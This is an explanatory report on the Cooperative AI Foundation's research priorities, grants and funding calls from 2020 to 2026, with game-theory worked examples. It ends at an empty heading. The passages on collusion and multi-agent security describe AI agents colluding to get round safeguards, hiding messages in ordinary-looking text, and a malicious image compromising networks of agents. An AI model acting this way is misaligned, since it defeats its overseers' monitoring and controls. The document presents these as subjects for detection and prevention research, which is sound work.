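# The Cooperative AI Foundation's research priorities and where they come from

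## The 2020 paper and the foundation's first years, 2020 to 2023

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations that use them, can cooperate when their goals differ. Its mission is to raise the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems in a way that benefits everyone. Cooperative intelligence means the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. The foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The donor became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. A few months before the commitment, *Open Problems in Cooperative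 AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) had set out the field that the foundation would support. Of the paper's eight authors, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel now sit on the foundation's board, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson advise it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also linked itself to the 2020 paper. An early mission statement referred readers who wanted further details to that paper and to a commentary in *Nature*. Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Larson and Graepel published the commentary, which included the first announcement of the foundation, in May 2021. The Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) recounts their argument that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They called for a science of cooperative AI that draws on psychology,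 law, history and economics. Three of the six, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, were among the five prospective trustees the foundation listed at the time.

### A mixed-motive setting, with numbers

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0.

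A and B each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they have a common interest in cooperating. But A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose the two sign a contract under which a defector pays a penalty *p*, and a court can detect the defection and collect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *p* by defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 2. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − *p* by defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation each side's best choice, whatever the other does.

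| A's choice | A receives if B cooperates | A receives if B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect, penalty of 3 | 2 | −2 |

The row for a penalty of 1.5 shows why a penalty that is too small fails. Each side would then want to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which is the structure of the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. With a penalty of 3, both sides cooperate, each receives 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

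The loss in the original game arises from a commitment problem, in which neither party can credibly bind itself to a future action. Dafoe and colleagues point out that more understanding or talk would not help, because both sides know all the payoffs.

### How the 2020 paper classifies opportunities for cooperation

Dafoe and his co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They sort the field along four dimensions, beginning with the degree of common interest. Games range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss and cooperation is impossible. Games in between are mixed-motive. Pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each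 and rank the outcomes from best to worst, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

AI research had nonetheless concentrated on the rare case of pure conflict, in games such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues tested this impression by counting citations, using keywords to guess what kind of game each paper studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) papers, about 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy, but the gap is wide. They suspect the reason is that computers can find solutions to two-player zero-sum games efficiently.

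It also matters whether the agents are humans or machines. Machines may exchange information faster than people and follow rational decision rules more closely, and a machine that works well with other machines may fail with humans. Some self-driving cars, for instance, coped with other autonomous vehicles but struggled when human drivers inched forward at intersections. Another dimension is whether the researcher considers the welfare of one individual who wants to do well among others or of a whole population, as a social planner would.

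The fourth dimension, scope, concerns the boundary with neighbouring fields. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system want what its user intends. It deals with what the paper calls "vertical" coordination between a machine and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" coordination among several principals, all of whose preferences count. The paper therefore takes agents' fundamental preferences as given and leaves the work of shaping them largely to alignment research.

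### Four groups of capabilities

*Understanding* means that an agent adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the likely behaviour of others, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. It need not involve explicit reasoning, since evolution or trial and error can produce it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher is willing to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, while the colleague prefers one of them. If the researcher does not know this, they may choose different problems and both lose. How a machine can learn preferences is an open problem. People may lack conscious access to their own, and agents with conflicting interests have reasons to misreport theirs. Better understanding can also hurt cooperation. In some experiments on shared funds, people contributed more when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that reflection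 leads some of them to consider defecting.

*Communication* is the explicit sharing of information about behaviour, intentions and preferences. It requires common ground, which is enough shared background for one agent to interpret another's message. Where interests conflict, agents also have an incentive to deceive, so talk alone may not remove an information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that another does not. A partial remedy is the costly signal, an action too hard to fake, such as getting a good grade in a difficult course. In 2020, it was still an open question how to build artificial agents that communicate cooperatively under mixed motives, and Dafoe and colleagues thought doing so might be a critical goal.

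*Commitment* is the ability to make credible promises or threats. A commitment device may change an agent's incentives, as the penalty above does, or remove options, as when an invading force burns its boats. A promise may be unconditional or may depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, B's best choice is to defect and get 5, but if A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B's best choice is to cooperate. Conditional commitments are harder for one party to construct alone, and most of those in society, including legal contracts, need the consent of several parties. One open problem is how to design languages for writing commitment contracts and specifying what counts as keeping them.

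*Institutions* are systems of beliefs, norms or rules that determine the "rules of the game". They range from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, through norms that people enforce by informal sanctions, to courts and constitutions. In the worked example, the institution is whatever makes the penalty enforceable. The paper's open questions include how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms, and how an algorithm could apply a norm to new circumstances and new partners. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is a harder and more important problem than playing well within them.

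All of this concerns capability, what an AI system can do. The 2020 paper hardly treats propensity, what a system tends to do, as a separate topic, because it takes preferences as given. The clearest exception is a question near the end about whether researchers can build test environments for "evaluating the coercive disposition of AI agents". That sentence is the paper's only precedent for the foundation's later calls, which cover capabilities and propensities together.

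From its introduction onwards, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" discusses AI that helps people cooperate with each other. Its examples include machine translation, reputation systems, trusted AI advisers, and Polis, a platform that uses opinions written in ordinary language to model what its users want. Dafoe and colleagues observe that developers usually build such tools for one product need, and they expect the tools to improve if their makers talk to people who study cooperation in general.

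### The downsides and the paper's reply

More cooperation can make outsiders worse off. Criminals cooperate through hidden markets and their reputation systems, and bidders in an auction can agree to fix prices. Price-fixing also damages useful competition, which rewards effort, reveals private information and helps allocate resources. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites work in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion between firms, even without explicit communication.

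A second worry is coercion, the use of threats or force to get something from another party. Many cooperative capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can also serve harm. Knowing what others want helps an agent find a fair bargain, but also helps it find their weak points, and a device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too. The two uses are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on punishment. The contract in the worked example succeeds because both parties expose themselves to a penalty.

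In reply, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend, on balance, to improve welfare. They offer three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect that will often be smaller. Second, gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same balance of strength. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic ones in both biological and cultural evolution.

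The chess comparison depends on the skill being "broadly distributed", and fails if one side acquires it well before the other. The authors say that the cancelling argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying it. The historical argument is weaker still, because we learn little about how those displaced fared from knowing which structures lasted. More practically, the authors propose looking for capabilities that favour cooperation over coercion, such as contracts that need every party's consent, trusted mediators, and hardware that can verify what an agent observed.

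The foundation adopted a policy very similar to the 2020 paper's, which it calls differential progress. It wants research to advance capabilities that raise social welfare across many environments faster than dual-use ones that also help with deception or threats. The foundation doesn't cite the paper on this point, but refers readers to a seminar in its own series for a fuller discussion.

### Clifton on conflict, Conitzer and Oesterheld on game theory

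The foundation's 2026 call for proposals also names two other works from these years. The earlier is Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. It aims to prevent catastrophic "cooperation failures", which include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, among AI systems powerful enough to shape the long-run course of civilisation. It stems from a grimmer concern than the work of Dafoe and his co-authors, because the Center exists to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center believes that strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of such suffering.

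Credibility and peaceful bargaining have their own sections in the agenda. A commenter on the version posted as the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda explains how a commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides have full information and can divide what they are fighting over. Suppose, for example, that two states dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state has a 0.7 probability of winning today but only 0.3 next year. Fighting now is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it and 30 − 10 = 20 to its rival. Both would do better with a lasting 70–30 split. But next year fighting will be worth 60 to the rival, which will demand at least that much and leave the declining state with 40 or less. Because the rival cannot commit now to forgoing that demand, the declining state attacks today.

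Researchers in each strand knew of the other's work. A later post by the Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Cooperative AI agenda as an example of related work done for other reasons. Clifton is now a trustee of CAIF and a grantmaking officer at its donor.

The other work, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), is a research agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents. It cites both the 2020 paper and Clifton. It opens with the objection that if developers aligned every AI system with human values, there might be no conflict left to study. Conitzer and Oesterheld answer with a game in which two agents each supply part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, which the agents split if they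 tie. If both choose 7, each receives 9. An agent that drops to 6 receives 10. The other then does better by going to 5, and so on downwards, until the only equilibrium is a quality of 0, with 2 for each. With more quality levels, the agents' goals can be made arbitrarily close to the human goal, and quality still collapses to 0. The example shows that aligning agents one at a time can fail. It doesn't show how often real systems face such incentives, which is an empirical question.

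Conitzer and Oesterheld then work through ways agents might still cooperate, which range from familiar to strange. The most familiar is repeating the game. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever, and each values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of its present worth. With the payoffs used earlier, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting once and facing defection afterwards is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation holds when γ is at least one half. But repetition can't help with a nuclear war, which is fought only once, and in a model of players on a social network, small changes in the parameters moved the whole group from full cooperation to none.

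Other ways of achieving cooperation suit software better than people. An AI agent may meet a copy of itself and reason that the copy will choose as it does. Agents may also be able to read each other's code. One program that Oesterheld devised cooperates outright with 1 per cent probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright and each level above copies it. In the worked example, a program that always defects would earn an average of only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against this program, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. However, most of these methods allow many equilibria, and standard learning algorithms tend to find the one in which everybody defects. Steering agents from different developers towards the same good equilibrium is, in the authors' view, an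 important and understudied problem.

### What the foundation asked for and what it paid for

The early mission statement listed three criteria for research: whether it would contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity (importance), whether the area lent itself to progress (tractability), and whether someone would do the work anyway (neglectedness). The Cooperative AI Foundation looked for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would have been unlikely without its support. A problem that several academic groups were already working on could therefore rank low, even if it was prestigious. The criteria would fit almost any charity that funds science. They didn't name research topics, which readers had to find in the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary.

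The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave its first major grant to theory research. According to its *Announcements*, it gave $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University, and CAIF's donor gave the lab another $3 million directly. The lab studies what Conitzer (2023), in the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, described as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". The 2023 agenda acknowledges support from both CAIF and the donor, and Conitzer is now one of the foundation's advisers. The 2026 call names that agenda, so it draws partly on work that the foundation helped pay for.

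A second grant from 2021, which the Cooperative AI Foundation lists at £166,370, helped Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford hire Christian Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher. The group studies machine learning in settings where several agents must each account for, and perhaps influence, how the others learn.

The third was for measurement. In 2023 the foundation gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The contest used Melting Pot, a test suite that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) had introduced with about 85 scenarios. Melting Pot tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar social situations. Its designers fill the scenarios with bots they have trained by reinforcement learning, which saves much of the labour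 of building each test by hand. For the contest, the organisers created new mixed-motive scenarios that called for coordination, bargaining, and enforcement or commitment. Entrants had to submit agents that could adapt to partners they had never met. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams and offered $10,000 in prizes.

Dafoe and his co-authors had called for training environments in which cooperative capabilities are crucial to success, learnable and measurable, and the contest closely fits that description. The foundation's description of the grant does not cite the paper, so this link too is only a resemblance. A successor contest at NeurIPS 2024 used agents built on language models and drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, according to Tilli's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025). *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios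 Using Concordia* (2025) explains that an agent in that contest first had to work out, through interaction, what cooperation consisted of in an unfamiliar setting.

Other projects that began in 2023 were more varied. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to define intention, including the shared intention that joint action requires. Wolfram Barfuss at Bonn received €172,000 to study when learning agents come to cooperate without being designed to. The largest 2023 grant on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list, $450,000, went to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine to study large language models in conversation with humans, including negotiation, deception and moral reasoning. The project description refers to the models' "cooperative capabilities and tendencies".

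## From an open call in 2024 to named research areas in 2025

In December 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a new grant programme with a call for research proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Call for Proposals* (2023), a listing on a funding website, gives the date as 8 December and the minimum grant as £10,000. The call repeated the foundation's mission almost word for word and invited proposals on any topic that fit the foundation's idea of cooperative AI. Researchers could apply at any of four deadlines during 2024.

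The 2024 open call disappointed the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, Cecilia Elena Tilli reported that a large majority of proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match the foundation's priorities. The foundation had funded three proposals for about £660,000 in total. This was less than half of the year's grant budget, so the budget must have exceeded £1.3 million. It had also asked for revisions to two more proposals, worth about £170,000. Tilli blamed the foundation's failure to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it most wanted.

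The foundation accepted three proposals, one after its team had revised it and two on conditions that came out of the reviews. Several applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted, although the foundation had encouraged them to. Others took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance. Reviewers also wrote detailed comments on work that the foundation was never going to fund.

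For 2025 the foundation therefore published a list of research areas and required every applicant to choose at least one. Applicants would first submit a pre-proposal of up to two pages. Those with the strongest would then write a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers before the final decision. To allow time for this exchange, the foundation planned two rounds a year instead of four. It also gave its own staff the decisions previously made by outside advisers, who had other jobs and changed from round to round. A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for up to 12 months of work done mainly by one person, and reviewers would consider how the grant might help that person's career.

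The foundation also decided to reject more proposals early, even though it can't find enough good ones. Tilli's reason is that reviewers' time is the scarcer resource. She expected to cut the effort spent on the early stages by about 40 per cent while losing very few good proposals, and to use the time saved to improve the best. This depends on reviewers recognising a good idea from two pages, though Tilli thought exceptional proposals were easy to spot.

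Tilli does not name the three funded projects, but the foundation's list of grants shows that the projects that began in 2024 were varied. The largest of these grants, $500,000, went to Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, who study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard received $233,264 to work out how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. One of his two approaches ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first policy has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the second has the higher product, 16 to 9. If the second person's utilities are multiplied by ten, which only changes the units, the sums become 19 and 44, which reverses the ranking, while the products become 90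 and 160, which leaves it unchanged. The foundation notes that the method therefore avoids comparing how strongly different people feel.

### The general rules of the 2025 call

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* call had a deadline of 18 January 2025. The foundation's *Assessment Criteria* for 2025 kept the three original criteria and added cost-effectiveness and risk, including the chance that a project contributes to more dangerous systems.

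The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* required proposals to concern mixed-motive settings. The foundation did not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards, because sharing removes the problem by assumption. Suppose a researcher takes the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and trains both agents on the sum of their payoffs. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate without a contract or a penalty. But rival companies will rarely train their agents on each other's profits, so we learn little from this result about what those agents would do. The rule also excludes problems of pure coordination, which the 2020 paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" counted as part of the field.

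The foundation generally would not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person either, even though that technically involves two agents. The 2020 paper had similarly distinguished its field from alignment research. The foundation also excluded work on how people cooperate to build AI. It described its interest as "AI for cooperation" rather than "cooperation for AI", so an agreement between laboratories to share computing power would not qualify just because it is cooperative and involves AI.

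Results also had to apply to advanced agents in complex settings. Many proposals that used multi-agent reinforcement learning had failed because reviewers doubted that the findings would generalise or scale. The foundation had paid for a multi-agent reinforcement learning contest in 2023. It did not require applicants to use language models, but it wanted them to justify training agents from scratch.

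### The two high priorities

The foundation gave high priority to two areas, capabilities and propensities, both largely about measurement. An agent may be able to deceive a trading partner but never do it, so testing either its capability or its propensity is not enough to determine the other.

For the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* area, researchers could propose ways to define these capabilities, measure them in the most advanced systems, or explain how they arise in training. They could also study what happens when one agent is much more capable than another. The foundation particularly wanted measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses, because many of these capabilities are dual-use. It also offered to fund research into how far developers can advance the beneficial ones separately, which its policy of differential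 progress assumes is possible. It expected to turn down studies of what causes the capabilities if they did not aim at general conclusions.

The foundation was already funding work close to this area. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at Michigan had received $347,424 for a project beginning in 2024 on measuring how cooperative new AI agents are. Their measures focus on outcomes, so they reward an agent for promoting others' welfare competently and inventively as well as for caring about it.

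The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to study the capabilities behind coercion. It was the foundation's first grant on the early-career track. Hatz's project aims to find practical ways to measure these capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of them. Good uses are hard to separate from bad ones because credible commitments serve both promises and threats. A test that only recorded whether an agent can commit itself would give both uses the same score.

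The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* area covers propensities such as spite, vengefulness, a preference for influence over other agents, and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. Some propensities help or harm depending on context. An agent that punishes defectors can keep a group cooperating, but two such agents that misread each other's moves can fall into a cycle of retaliation. The foundation would fund work on defining and measuring propensities, on their causes, and on whether they persist through further optimisation, such as more training towards another goal.

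Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study what causes models to acquire goals that concern how well others do, such as spite. Taylor wants to know whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could choose data that favours cooperative goals.

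### Why a cooperative agent must not be exploitable

The foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is altruistic, but few people would want it to act for them. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, it would get 0 against an agent that always defects, and the defector would get 50. If the agent instead plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. It would have received 30 by cooperating throughout. Tit for tat limits the agent's loss and makes exploitation a poor choice, while two agents that follow it still cooperate in every round.

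The call cites "Welfare Diplomacy" by Mukobi and colleagues (2023) as an example of how to study this. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. In the standard game, one power's gain is another's loss. "Welfare Diplomacy" changes the rules so that each year a country earns a point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. A country with five centres and three units would earn two points. Players try to maximise their own points, and all of them can do well by disarming, but a country that disarms is easier to attack.

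The researchers prompted language models to play the game without training them for it. The best models they tested achieved high total welfare, but other players could exploit them. These models are now several generations old, so the finding may not apply to current ones, but it shows why total welfare among well-behaved players is an incomplete measure. The foundation later granted $150,974 to a related project by Eugene Vinitsky at New York University. His agents have to learn the conventions of unfamiliar partners from a few interactions, and he planned to use Welfare Diplomacy to test whether they can form stable coalitions and withstand exploiters.

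### Incentives among self-interested agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* area covers ways to make cooperation benefit agents that are assumed to be selfish. One approach is peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or punish each other without a central authority. The foundation wanted methods that produce high welfare when all agents adopt them, give no agent a reason to drop them, and still work when some agents have not adopted them.

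A simple payment scheme illustrates these requirements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 but owes 2.5, leaving it with 2.5. Against a defector, a player gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore best either way. If one player withdraws its promise before play begins, the other no longer gains by cooperating, so it defects. The player that withdrew still cooperates for the payment, and both end up with 2.5, which is less than 3 but more than the 1 they would get without any promises. The scheme meets all three requirements as long as the promises are binding. Making promises binding is hard in practice, and the foundation also asked for secure ways for agents to make commitments and contracts.

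Researchers could also propose to scale up opponent-shaping, in which an agent acts to steer what other agents learn. In 2023 the foundation had given Akbir Khan at University College London £10,000 to test such methods in more complex games. In 2025 it warned that the technique is potentially dual-use, since an agent that can steer others towards cooperation might also steer them into being exploited. It would reject projects whose risks outweighed their benefits.

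Other work in this area would use what economists call mechanism design, in which a central designer sets the rules. The foundation encouraged applicants to name a real institution that could play this role, and it did not prioritize auctions, the subject of much of the existing research. It had already given Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard $140,000 for a 2024 project in which a leader, possibly the designer of the game, commits to a strategy first to promote cooperation among the others. It had also given Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington $293,574 to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents and what communication contributes.

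### AI that helps people cooperate

For the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* area, researchers could build tools for collective decisions, negotiation or the design of institutions, but the tools had to deal directly with conflicting interests. Software that summarised documents for negotiators and most chatbots would not count. The foundation wanted work on high-stakes problems, such as climate change, armed conflict and democratic policymaking. It did not expect to fund work on social media, self-driving cars or market efficiency unless the results would apply to other important domains. It had received many unsuitable proposals on healthcare and agriculture.

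Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard is a good example of what the foundation wanted, although it is dated 2024 to 2027, so it may have come from the earlier call. Doshi-Velez has $213,707 to develop AI support for negotiations in humanitarian crises, where several parties form and re-form coalitions. Reinforcement learning produces strategies for building coalitions, while language models extract key information from case files. The project will test the combination on ordinary users in invented scenarios and on teams of frontline negotiators. The foundation advised applicants to compare such tools with how well people do without them.

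### Networks, hidden information, collusion and security

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* area, researchers could study behaviour, goals or capabilities that appear only when agents interact. They could also study how the number of agents or the structure of a network makes a system unstable, how to monitor it, and how failures are correlated. For example, ten agents that each fail on 1 per cent of days will almost never all fail on the same day if their failures are independent, but may do so on as many as 1 per cent of days if they all rely on the same flawed model. The foundation wanted results that would hold for large and complex systems, but acknowledged that it would be hard to learn anything about advanced systems in this area.

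The area called "information asymmetries and transparency" covers how private information can prevent agreement. Suppose a seller has a cost of 3, and the buyer values the item at 10 with probability 0.6 and at 4 with probability 0.4, but only the buyer knows which. If the seller must name one price, asking for 10 brings an expected profit of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, while asking for 4 brings a profit of 1. The seller therefore asks for 10, and a buyer who values the item at 4 walks away even though both could have gained from a sale. Telling the seller "I value it at 4" doesn't help, because a buyer who values it at 10 would say the same. If the buyer's AI agent could prove the lower valuation, the seller could accept a lower price and both would gain.

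Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's researchers, lists two further areas, collusion and multi-agent security. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as agents working together to get round a safeguard. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* guidelines, researchers could develop ways to detect collusion, including through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, or to prevent it, such as by controlling how agents communicate. The foundation was especially interested in a large, ambitious benchmark. It was unlikely to fund a study that only found a correlation between some condition and collusion in a single setting.

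The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* area covers weaknesses that arise only in systems of multiple agents. Researchers could study how several AI systems together might overcome safeguards that hold for each alone, or whether cooperation survives when an attacker adds a few malicious agents. The foundation was unlikely to fund work that companies would probably do anyway.

Collusion and security may not have ranked below the others. Caltech marks only capabilities and propensities as high priority and doesn't rank the remaining six. But an index on the foundation's website lists six "priority research areas" that don't include collusion or security, and its heading for secondary areas is empty. The foundation may have moved the two down or dropped them after the call opened, though it does not say so.

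### How the areas compare with the 2020 paper

The 2020 paper grouped cooperative capabilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The foundation organised its 2025 areas differently, so the matches below are based on resemblance.

| 2025 area | Counterpart among the four groups |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (high priority) | All four |
| Propensities (high priority) | None |
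| Incentives among self-interested agents | Commitment, institutions |
| AI that helps people cooperate | Institutions, in part |
| Networks and emergent properties | None |
| Information asymmetries and transparency | Communication, understanding |
| Collusion | None |
| Multi-agent security | None |

Two of the four areas without a counterpart have some precedent elsewhere in the paper. Its discussion of downsides covers collusion between pricing algorithms, and one sentence near the end mentions the coercive disposition of agents. Giving propensities high priority is the foundation's largest departure from the paper, which took agents' preferences as given. A funder that expects companies to deploy agents with tendencies acquired in training needs to know what those tendencies are. The foundation also turned several of the paper's side issues into separate areas, so a researcher could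 now apply for funding to study what goes wrong among agents without proposing a new way for them to cooperate.

### Other grants, and the missing second round

One grant from 2025 fits the published rules less well. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) received 373,000 kronor for a preliminary study of the risks that interacting AI agents may pose to international peace and security. The study is meant to raise awareness among diplomats and help plan a possible larger project on how governments should handle these risks together. The call excluded advocacy, but the Cooperative AI Foundation had invited people with advocacy ideas to contact it separately, and the grant may have come about that way. The foundation said in July 2025 that it had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them.

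The second round planned for 2025 appears not to have taken place. In the same July update, the foundation said it would announce new grant applications "in the near future", but its list of blog posts shows no further call for research proposals until June 2026, when it launched a $10 million call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. By then its priorities had changed again. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* for 2026 ruled out work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including at cooperating, unless the work had a clear safety motivation.

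## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks and the study of agent properties

In February 2025, a month after applications for the 2025 call closed, the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Dafoe and his co-authors had concentrated in 2020 on the skills that help agents cooperate, whereas Hammond and his co-authors concentrate on how and why groups of AI agents fail. They cite the 2020 paper and the agendas by Clifton and by Conitzer and Oesterheld as related work.

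Lewis Hammond of the foundation led the report, which has 44 authors. Three of them, Hughes, Leibo and Larson, also wrote the 2020 paper, and Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld all contributed. Others, including Wolfram Barfuss, Akbir Khan and Michael Wellman, had received grants from the foundation. In its announcement, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the report as the work of staff and co-authors from academia and industry. According to a note in the report, not every author endorses every claim, and the authors' views are not necessarily the foundation's.

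### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. *Conflict* occurs when their goals partly differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. *Collusion*, as in the 2025 call, is unwanted cooperation. One of the report's examples is German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In markets with two competitors, adopting the algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent.

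Conflict has an unusual meaning here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual defection counts as conflict because each side would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Exploitation, where one side defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets 0, does not count, because no other outcome would help the loser without leaving the winner worse off.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion are different because the agents' own incentives produce them, and a more capable agent may act on those incentives more effectively. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later.

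### The seven risk factors

The risk factors are mechanisms that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that bear on a joint decision and others do not. | The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. |
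| Network effects | A group's behaviour depends on how its members connect, so a small change in a member or a link can have a large effect. | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times. Its correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96 per cent to under 60. |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour some behaviours over others, including harmful ones. | Agents that do well only by outdoing others may become spiteful. |
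| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other can enter feedback loops, cycles or chaos. | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. |
| Commitment and trust | Parties lose mutual gains because they cannot rely on each other's promises. | An owner can easily create or delete an agent, so others have little reason to trust it. |
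| Emergent agency | A group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. | A termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. |
| Multi-agent security | Interacting agents create new methods of attack and new targets. | In one study, a single malicious image could compromise a network of up to a million agents. |

### Private information and failed bargains

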